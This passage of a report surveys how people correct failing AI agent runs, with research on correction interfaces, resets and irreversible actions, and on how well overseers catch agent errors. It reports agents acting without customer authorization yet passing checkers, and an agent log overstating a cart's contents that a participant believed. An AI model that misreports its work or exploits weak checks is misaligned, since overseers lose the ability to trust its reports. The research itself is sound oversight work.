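# Human repair of failing AI agent tasks, and how to compare it fairly with full automation

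## What is human repair of a failing agent task?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a web search, and uses the result to choose its next step. Agents write software, handle customer requests and operate websites. Some attempts fail because the agent misreads what someone wanted, overlooks a rule or acts on a guess. Human repair is the work a person does to turn a failing attempt into a success, which can range from supplying one fact to taking over the task. This report covers only unintentional mistakes, because agents that work against the people overseeing them raise different problems.

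Companies that deploy agents have to decide how much human repair to pay for, and researchers want to know whether an agent does better with a person's help than alone. Both need terms that separate the agent's contribution from the person's, which the everyday phrase "a human in the loop" does not do.

### Agent, run, harness, checker, operator

A run is one attempt at a task, including the full record of actions and observations. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several runs per task because a model's outputs vary, so the same agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

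The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. An agent's score always reflects both the model and its harness, and the set-up can change that score a good deal. In internal experiments, Anthropic varied the computing resources for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as building software from source, and found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the leanest and most generous configurations. A score for "the agent alone" therefore applies to a particular harness and machine.

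The checker is the test that decides whether a run achieved the task. A good checker looks at the actual result, not the agent's report of it. If an agent tells a customer that a booking went through, for example, the checker should look for the reservation in the database. A checker can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen, but the checker marked the run a failure. A person who repaired that run to satisfy the checker would have left the customer worse off.

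The operator is the person who watches, corrects or teaches the agent. Depending on the product, the operator may be the customer, an employee of the company or an engineer, and these people know different things. An intervention is any input a person gives, during or after a run, to change what the agent does.

### One booking, three runs

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on the same airline task under three arrangements. The benchmark has 397 tasks for testing agents with varying amounts of human participation. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the human.

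The setting comes from an older benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an airline agent has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read from it and six that write to it. According to the tool list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), the agent can look up a reservation, search for direct flights, change the flights on a booking, or transfer the customer to a human employee.

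In the task, a customer with a business-class reservation (M05KNL) asks for the cheapest flight on the following day. The customer wants economy and has two particular flights in mind, but doesn't mention either preference in the opening request.

With no human available, the agent looks up the reservation, keeps the business cabin and commits the change. The cabin is wrong, and the customer never agreed to the new booking. In the second run, the agent asks which cabin and flights the customer wants, shows the itinerary it has found, and requests authorization before it writes to the database, and the run passes. In the third run, the agent and customer also discuss which airport is acceptable, whether the price and dates are right, and whether the agent may read the record. This run also passes, but takes 50% more turns than the second.

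A person can supply three different things in a case like this, and it pays to keep them apart.

A person repairing a failing task can supply missing information, better judgement or permission. Only the customer knew that the cabin should be economy, and better reasoning would not have helped the agent find this in the database. An airline employee watching the screen might notice that "cheapest" doesn't specify a cabin, or that the agent has overlooked a cheaper connection, without knowing anything about this customer's wishes. The customer's "yes, I authorize" makes the change legitimate, though it adds no information about flights and doesn't improve the choice. A stronger model might make the employee's judgement unnecessary, but it would still need the customer to specify the cabin and authorize the change.

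In the first run, the agent could not ask the user anything. In Wu and colleagues' no-human setting, the harness has no tool for asking questions, and the prompt mentions no user to contact. The agent could only guess at the cabin and had no way to get permission, so its failure is weak evidence about its judgement or its ability to rebook a flight.

An ordinary checker can miss that an agent acted without permission. An agent passes a *τ²-Bench* task if the database ends in exactly the state that the reference actions produce and the agent has told the customer every required fact, as *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains in reusing the test. A language model also grades compliance with airline policy, but in *AppSci-Bench* that grade has zero weight. The original *τ-bench* (2024) openly acknowledges this gap, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit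 confirmation and still earns full reward. An agent that guessed "economy" and happened to choose the right flights without asking anyone could pass the airline task in the same way. To catch this, someone has to compare the agent's actions with the approvals in the log.

### Three channels

Wu and colleagues sort human input into three channels, according to what the input acts on.

- **Clarification** acts on the information the agent needs: which cabin, which account, which of two conflicting dates.
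- **Feedback** acts on something the agent has already produced, such as a plan, a draft or a proposed itinerary.
- **Control** acts on the execution of an action. The person approves it, blocks it, changes it, or carries it out personally.

The agent can open any of these channels by asking, and the person can open them unprompted. When the agent asks, its run pauses, the harness passes the request to the human, and the reply goes into the agent's memory before the run resumes. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of the field by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), also divides what people contribute into information, feedback and control.

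Wording is a poor guide to the channel, so Wu and colleagues classify each event by its effect. They check first for control, which is input that determines whether, how or by whom an action happens. They then check for feedback, which evaluates or corrects existing work. Only the remaining events can be clarification. "Do not send that message" is therefore control when a message is waiting to go out, while a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. Asking a person which account to use is clarification, but asking them to log in is control because they then perform the step.

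The channels do not correspond exactly to information, judgement and permission. Suppose the agent proposes a business-class itinerary and the customer replies that it should be economy. Under the rule, this reply is feedback because it corrects an existing proposal, but it supplies a missing fact. Within the control channel, an operator who approves an action gives permission, while one who takes over and picks the flights by hand also contributes judgement. A log of channels records how help entered the run, but someone has to read the messages to learn what the help consisted of.

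### Five levels of human involvement

How much a person takes part is a separate matter from how. Wu and colleagues use a five-level scale:

| Level | Name | Who does what | Open channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | The agent works with no human involvement | None |
| A2 | Minimal human input | The agent works by itself and turns to the person only at key points | Limited clarification or approval |
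| A3 | Equal partnership | Agent and person go back and forth | All three |
| A4 | Agent-assisted | The person leads and may step in unasked; the agent still executes | All three, with more human initiative |
| A5 | Human-driven | The person runs the task throughout; the agent drafts, suggests and does subtasks | Continuous feedback and control |

The three airline runs are at A1, A3 and A4. In the experiments at A3, the simulated person mostly waits for the agent to ask, so an agent that does not recognise it has a problem gets little help.

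In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) devised the H1 to H5 scale to record how much human involvement a job task needs, and collected ratings from 1,500 workers. In HAS-Bench, the experimenter instead sets the level by fixing the prompt, the channels and the person's authority, then runs the same task at several levels. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to what people did in 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website. They placed 72% at H4, where the human leads, and 18.2% at H1 or H2. The sample left out agent products such as Claude Code, so the figures do not show how people supervise agents.

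The scale's creators stress that a higher level does not mean higher quality. The level also doesn't measure repair, since a person may steer a task at A4 without anything going wrong, or rescue a failing one at A2 with a single word.

### Repair, re-teaching and routine approval

Repair requires a run that has already gone wrong, and nobody repaired any of the three airline runs. The agent that succeeded asked about the cabin before it had made a mistake, and nobody corrected the run that failed. The comparison still shows that a task can fail under one arrangement and succeed under another. A customer who answers a business-class proposal with "economy, please" repairs the run. So does an employee who sets the agent aside and enters the change by hand, which is a takeover. If the agent notices the wrong cabin and corrects it without help, that is self-recovery rather than human repair.

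Re-teaching is meant to improve later runs. The airline might store a rule in the agent's instructions or memory to ask about the cabin when a customer wants the cheapest flight, so the next customer doesn't have to make the same correction. Zou and colleagues divide feedback by whether it arrives before, during or after the task, and note that feedback given afterwards can improve future work but not the finished task. One correction can both fix the current task and improve later ones if somebody stores it, but the two results need separate evidence. Getting M05KNL into economy does not show that the agent will handle the next booking properly, and an excellent rule may come too late to help M05KNL.

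The airline's policy also requires approval for every booking change, whether or not anything is wrong. An operator who approves fifty correct changes has repaired nothing, though the log counts fifty interventions. If the customer refuses the next change because the cabin is wrong, the same approval step becomes the start of a repair. Counting every human input as repair therefore overstates how much repair took place, probably by a lot in a service business.

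### Counting attempts: pass@k

Some failed runs need no repair, because the agent would succeed on a second try. A plain rerun is a fresh attempt at the same task with no new information. The usual measure of what reruns can achieve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

If an agent passes a certain task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 0.30. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so its pass@3 is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. Its pass@3 is more than double its pass@1 even though nobody gave the agent any information between attempts.

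In practice the true success rate (here 30%) is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from recorded runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten runs and three successes, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three runs, and C(7, 3) = 35 of those picks contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Putting 3/10 into the earlier formula would give 0.657, but that method underestimates pass@k on average. Wu and colleagues run each task once in their main experiments, so their pass@1 is the share of tasks that passed.

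A high pass@k is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded and discard the others. On a benchmark, each attempt starts from a clean copy of the database, but a real airline cannot rebook M05KNL three times and keep the version that worked. For such uses, Anthropic suggests a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has a pass@3 of about 98% but a pass^3 of about 42%.

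### Two purposes of evaluation

People evaluate agents for two purposes. One is to learn how capable an agent is alone, which helps a developer choose between models or a company decide what it can safely leave unattended. The other is to learn how well the whole system works, including the people in it, and how much of their time it takes. An airline that is about to let customers use an agent wants to know this about both its customers and its staff.

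Adding a person can raise or lower an agent's score. Barres and colleagues tested agents on telephone support in two modes. In one, the agent controlled every tool itself. In the other, the customer held the phone and the agent had to talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Success fell by around 20% in the second mode. Having to guide the customer made that task harder, whereas the customer in M05KNL has what the agent is missing.

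The A1 result on a task like M05KNL is a poor measure of capability, because the agent lacks facts and authority that any human clerk would get by asking. Wu and colleagues account for this when they study rising levels of human involvement. They leave out the service tasks, where the customer owns key information, and use coding and research tasks, where the agent has the task description from the start. They also discard any scenario that an autonomous agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically. That is sensible in a benchmark about collaboration, but it means the solo agent lacks something by design. A fairer test of the agent alone would give it the customer's facts and the authority to act from the start.

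The score with a customer present has the opposite defect, because it mixes the agent's skill with whatever the customer contributes. On HAS-Bench's retail tasks, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 both pass 39.4% at A3, but at A1 they pass 10.6% and 25.5%. A shop would have no reason to prefer either model for unattended work if it saw only the A3 scores, and the A1 scores alone would not lead it to expect equal results with customers present.

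## How can a person correct an agent during a run?

In an ordinary chat window, a person can correct an agent only by typing a reply. Other tools let the person rewrite the agent's plan, return to an earlier step and change it, alter a single action before it executes, or take over the mouse. Some of these methods change only the text the model reads, while others change the files, web pages or records it is working on. Corrections often go wrong when the text no longer matches those files, pages or records.

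### Interrupting with a message

The simplest correction is a message sent during the run. The operator watches the agent's actions on screen, pauses the run and types the message. The harness can then end the agent's unfinished turn and insert the message as a new user turn, as *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes. The agent receives the message before choosing its next action, but any files it has edited and forms it has filled in stay as they are. The cruder alternative is to abort the run, edit the instructions and start again, which also discards whatever the agent had got right.

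*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents respond to such messages on 165 web tasks. For each task, a language model wrote a faulty opening request and a follow-up message that corrected it by adding, revising or retracting something. The agent first worked on the faulty request. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. When the message added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, the most of the six models tested, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

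For Opus, the added requirement turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure, while 73 tasks failed either way. The researchers made every message necessary for the right answer, so the 70 new successes reflect facts the agent lacked without the messages as well as its ability to change course.

In one failure, an agent on a map website was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a Pittsburgh landmark. The "From" field kept the old starting point, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field, recalculated the route and answered. An operator who sends a correction should therefore check the page as well as the agent's reply.

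### Editing the plan

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, lets an operator correct the agent before it acts. A lead agent called the Orchestrator turns the request into a list of steps in plain English and assigns each step to a specialised agent (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025, *Magentic-UI*). If the operator wants a spreadsheet of recent research papers, a web-browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent builds the file. The operator can add, delete, rewrite or regenerate steps, and the agents don't start until the operator accepts the plan. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* argues that editing the plan takes time up front but can save much more during execution.

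The operator can also pause the run later and ask for a change. The Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it decides the plan needs replacing, it drafts a new one and asks the operator to approve it.

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in hour-long sessions, each with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Participants often edited the plan beforehand to add their own preferences, and found this easy. Changes during the run had mixed results. Three participants were disappointed that the agent had not taken their changes into account, and one complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do." This is probably because one step of the plan can cover many browser actions, and the browsing agent can improvise within a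 step without going back to the Orchestrator.

Four participants wanted to change a step that the agent had already completed and run the task again from there.

### Going back and changing a message

AGDebugger, a tool for developers, does this for teams of agents. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested it on a team of five agents, also led by an Orchestrator. The agents coordinate by sending each other messages, so an operator can change an agent's instructions by editing a message.

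AGDebugger shows the operator the messages sent so far and those still waiting, and lets the operator run the team of agents freely or advance it one message at a time. The tool saves the state of every agent before each message. When the operator edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to that point, starts a new branch of the conversation and delivers the edited text as if another agent had written it. The old branch stays on screen for comparison. The operator can also reset without editing, which gives the team another try from that point and can serve as a control in experiments.

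AGDebugger restores an earlier state only approximately. It returns the browsing agent to the same web address and scroll position, but does not restore the scripts running on the page or the data on the website's server. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" checkpoint and expect the agents to check their current state before continuing.

Six people with experience of language models used the tool to diagnose two failed runs from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The questions were how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season, and which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages. Participants spent 15 minutes on each run, using the full tool for one and a version without resets for the other. Their diagnoses were equally good with both versions. They typically read for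 about ten minutes before trying an edit, and five of the six preferred the full tool.

Eight new participants then tried to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. They had 30 minutes and a list of the errors the first group had found. Only two succeeded, although the eight rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific. For example, instead of asking the agent to identify the player with the most walks, one participant told it to sort the table by walks and use the first row. Five of the other edits simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

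Some edits failed because participants did not know how the agents worked. For instance, they asked the browsing agent to visit three websites at once, when it could handle only one task per instruction. Timing also seemed to matter, since both successful participants had edited messages early in the run. After a late edit, the model's context still contains a long history that conflicts with the edit.

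Participants often could not tell whether an edit had worked, because a model's replies vary even when nobody changes anything. The team had consistently failed both questions, so the two successes were probably not luck. But Epperson and colleagues do not report rerunning the successful edits, so it is unclear how reliably they would work.

### Stepping through individual actions

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a standard tool for pausing and inspecting programs, to agents that write software. The operator sees two conversations side by side, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and the tools. Each event has a one-sentence summary, and a separate panel shows how the code has changed.

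AgentStepper can pause before the harness sends a prompt, after the model replies, before a tool executes and after the tool returns its result. At each pause, the operator can edit what comes next and let the run continue. The model still decides what to do if the operator edits the prompt, but replacing the tool call amounts to a one-step takeover because the operator makes the decision.

Editing a tool's result is riskier, because it changes only what the model reads. If a software test fails and the operator changes the result to "passed", the code is still broken. Such edits are useful for testing how an agent responds to different results, but as a repair they would mislead the agent.

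Hutter and Pradel recruited twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six read ordinary logs in a code editor. In the first task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The two groups did about equally well, scoring 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs.

In each of the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in an agent's harness. In one, a tool reported success without applying the agent's change to the code. AgentStepper users found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the log readers. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user who already knew the agents. AgentStepper users also reported less frustration, rating it 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the log readers.

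On each of the two bug tasks, three of five AgentStepper users found the bug, compared with one of six log readers. The researchers call the difference on both tasks statistically significant, but the samples are too small to support much confidence. If the tools were equally good, the chance of a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour would be about one in five, based on an exact test. Participants worked from recorded runs, so the study tested how well people find faults, and nobody used live editing to repair a run.

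### Taking over and handing back

Doing a step is sometimes easier than explaining it. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University that lets the person and the agent take turns on the same web page. The agent highlights the button or field it intends to use, explains why, and waits up to five seconds. The agent then goes ahead unless the person rejects or pauses the action, in which case they can click and type on the page themselves.

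CowPilot records what the person does during a takeover. Raw browser events include a lot of irrelevant movement, so a language model translates them into the actions the agent uses (clicks, typing and page visits), with short descriptions. When the person presses "resume", the agent receives the full history of its own and the person's actions and chooses the next step. In one example, the agent reached a list of forums but could not find the "space" forum. The person opened it and handed back control, and the agent found the post and its comments.

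In Magentic-UI, the browser is embedded in the interface, and the person takes control by using it. The interface then prompts them to tell the agent about any changes they made. This puts more responsibility on the person. For example, if an airline employee switches a booking to economy by hand but doesn't tell the agent, the agent could still be working from the old request and switch the cabin back.

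A takeover does not always solve the problem. In the Magentic-UI study, two participants took control but still could not get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

### What a reset does not undo

Every reset involves two kinds of state: the conversation the model reads, and everything the agent has changed outside it, such as files, bookings and sent messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far a person or program can reverse their effects on the outside world.

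| Type of action | Can anyone undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file, which someone can delete |
| Compensable | No, but a further action can make up for it | Sending an e-mail and then a correction; cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleted data with no backup |

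When a correction arrives, one method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The agent keeps its work from before that action, reverses or compensates for the rest as far as possible, and plans again. Suppose a customer asks for economy after an agent has looked up a reservation, saved a change to business class and e-mailed a confirmation. The agent can keep the lookup result, but it has to change the booking again, perhaps for a fee, and send a second e-mail.

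Zhai and colleagues tested the method in 1,008 runs with simulated tools. It matched the quality of starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many steps. But the researchers had labelled every tool with its type in advance, and ordinary websites don't provide such labels. No method can undo an irreversible action, however capable the model is.

In Claude Code, a coding agent, the conversation and the files can easily stop matching. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each user prompt and lets the user restore the conversation, the code or both. If the user restores only the conversation, later edits stay on disk but the agent no longer has a record of making them. Developers who build on the same software face the opposite problem, because the rewind function described in Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide restores files but leaves the conversation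 unchanged. The agent may then still read about edits that have been undone.

Even restoring both can leave some changes in place, because Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover files changed by shell commands, most edits by helper agents, or most changes the user makes outside the program.

Restoring the conversation can also take more than deleting messages. Zhai and colleagues assume the harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that abandoned steps can survive in saved session history, in long-term memory or on the server that runs the model. It cites an audit in which leftover computations on the server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the prompt.

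Resetting an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new damage. If the agent sent a payment after that checkpoint, it no longer has a record of the payment and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that the agent tends to word the repeated request slightly differently, so it goes out as a new request. Only 27 of the surveyed works offered any way to roll back. *ACRFence* (2026) collected reports of such accidents in agent software, including e-mails sent twice.

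In the survey's remedy, the harness records irreversible actions and reuses the recorded results after a reset, so that the agent doesn't repeat them. A harness can also hold e-mails and other outgoing actions in a queue until someone checks them. Magentic-UI asks for approval before risky steps. Its developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model judges the uncertain cases. The person can then approve or reject the action, though four participants in the user study wanted a third option, such as changing the plan.

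### What should a correction contain?

All of these tools leave the operator to decide what to tell the agent. The most direct evidence on what to tell it comes from feedback written by software. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) built VeriHarness, in which a program checks each of the model's plans and returns feedback if the plan fails. They tested two small models on 50 text-adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts to win.

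In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The most basic feedback was only that command 1 (counting from zero) was not allowed. A fuller version gave the location of the error and the observed value, "open chest". The fullest version also listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest. With that list, the model's next plan won the game.

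The table shows how many of the 50 games each model won.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and allowed alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, observed value and allowed alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the alternatives, and most of it came from repairs rather than first attempts. Qwen won 8 games on its first attempt with the basic message and 9 with the fullest feedback. On later attempts, it won 6 of the remaining 42 games with the basic message and 27 of the remaining 41 with the fullest feedback. Extra attempts did not make up for the information missing from the basic message. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 with that message whether it had four attempts or eight.

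Ray and Goyal did not test feedback from people, but two of their findings probably apply to it. Ordinary prose worked about as well as labelled fields, so an operator doesn't need a special format. Saying what the agent could do instead should also help. A person can often name one good action, such as "book economy" or "sort the table first", even though they can rarely list every valid one. The most common edits in the AGDebugger study did something similar, though most of those participants still failed.

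The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over. The checking program could identify exactly which commands the game would accept, while a person can misread the problem or suggest something impossible. Each new plan also started from a fresh copy of the game, so a failed attempt left nothing to clean up. Stronger models might also find the alternatives without help.

The experiment was also a poor test of how much it helps to point out where an error is. The basic message already gave the number of the failed command, and every retry included the rejected plan, so stating the location again added almost nothing. An agent that misread a request forty steps earlier gets no such message, so a person who can point to the mistake may help a great deal.

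Any feedback depends on a person or an automated check detecting the failure. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, with one visible test for each. Its first answers passed all 15 visible tests, so the harness never triggered a repair. One answer was wrong, and only a hidden test detected the error.

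## Can people find the mistake, and when should they step in?

Before correcting an agent's mistake, a person has to notice it and decide whether to step in at once or give the agent a chance to fix it. People often miss mistakes while feeling sure of their judgement. Deciding when to step in is also hard, because agents fix many of their own mistakes within a few steps.

### Why people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using CowPilot, the browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns. Each person did ten tasks from a standard benchmark, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs. On the benchmark tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps per run and the person averaged 1.6.

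Participants often stepped in to correct the agent when it clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or kept repeating a useless action. They also stepped in when it went against their preferences. Sometimes the agent had overlooked a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the person had never mentioned the preference, such as a toothpaste brand they only thought of when the agent picked a different one. As with the cabin in the airline example, the agent lacked this information. People also helped with difficult pages, such as those with drop-down menus or CAPTCHAs, and some stopped the agent before it did something irreversible.

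Guo and colleagues measured how often, how much and how late each participant stepped in, and whether they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four styles:

- **Hands-off** users almost never stepped in.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often, also fairly late, and took turns with the agent.
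- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently handed control back.

The researchers chose to use four groups, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the natural divisions. But the styles show that how often people intervene depends on the person as well as on the agent's mistakes.

The researchers also trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the person would intervene. People intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set, so a program that never predicted an intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, also scored 85.3%. It flagged 16 steps, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 interventions. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63% is over untrained models, and the untrained Gemma flagged almost nine in ten steps.

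Guo and colleagues then added trained predictors to the browser extension, so that it asked for help only when the user seemed likely to intervene. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the ratings did not measure whether more tasks succeeded.

Predicting when people step in is different from predicting when they should, because if a participant overlooked an error, the training data marks that step as needing no help.

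### Do people notice errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One study used the pizza, tuna-recipe and aquarium tasks described in the previous section. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In one pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

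Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart probably encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan without showing that a step was badly executed.

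For the final study, the researchers built a full interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

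| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and people were more confident when they were fooled. The ticks may partly explain this, because the researchers filled them in by hand from the agent's own record, and a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only slightly more certain. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

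Checking more does not help much if people check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs had a silent defect, meaning they were wrong but passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

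In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own. But only 35 cases included a targeted check that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

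An obvious failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a program that had visibly failed its tests. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but those 11 cases came from only six people. If the pattern is real, better agents will be harder to supervise, because people will see fewer obvious failures and so check less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument, using the term "irony of automation" from older research on industrial control.

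### How often do agents recover without help?

Some errors don't need a person to fix them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) present ReInBench, a dataset of 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs of web and desktop tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help.

Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers then checked every label. For each error, the annotators recorded the step where it began and an observable condition that would show the agent had resolved it. The recovery point was the first step that met this condition. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's website to continue the search.

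An agent can also recover without any sign that it has recognised the error. This happened in 172 of the 725 cases. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then choose the right product and carry on.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 268 (46%) |
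| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 226 (66%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 165 (61%) |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (33%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from more of them. The gap in recovery was about as large on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors. GPT-5's lower recovery rate is hard to interpret because the model did different tasks in a different harness, and the annotators had no screenshots of its runs. All four models are now old, and current ones may well recover more often.

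The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. Waiting a few steps therefore gives an agent a good chance to fix an error, and waiting much longer helps less.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some errors and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the successes, since both recovery and success are more likely on easy tasks.

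An operator could easily decide when to wait if they could tell at the start which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF to identify those errors. It takes the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, as input, and combines a language model's assessment with the predictions of classifiers trained on past errors. On 238 test errors from the three desktop agents, ReCoF was right 74 to 77% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 56 to 67% for always predicting recovery.

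ReCoF caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that lasted, and about 30% of its warnings were false alarms. Its warnings would be useful hints for an operator, but the lack of a warning would be a poor reason to ignore an error. ReCoF would do worse in practice, because the researchers gave it errors that annotators had already found. They also did not intervene in any tasks, so the test cannot show whether following ReCoF's advice would help complete more of them.

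### What can an interruption cost?

An intervention can break a run that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an automated critic, a small language model watching for signs of failure. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the interventions cut the MiniMax-M2.1 model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

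Whether intervening pays depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

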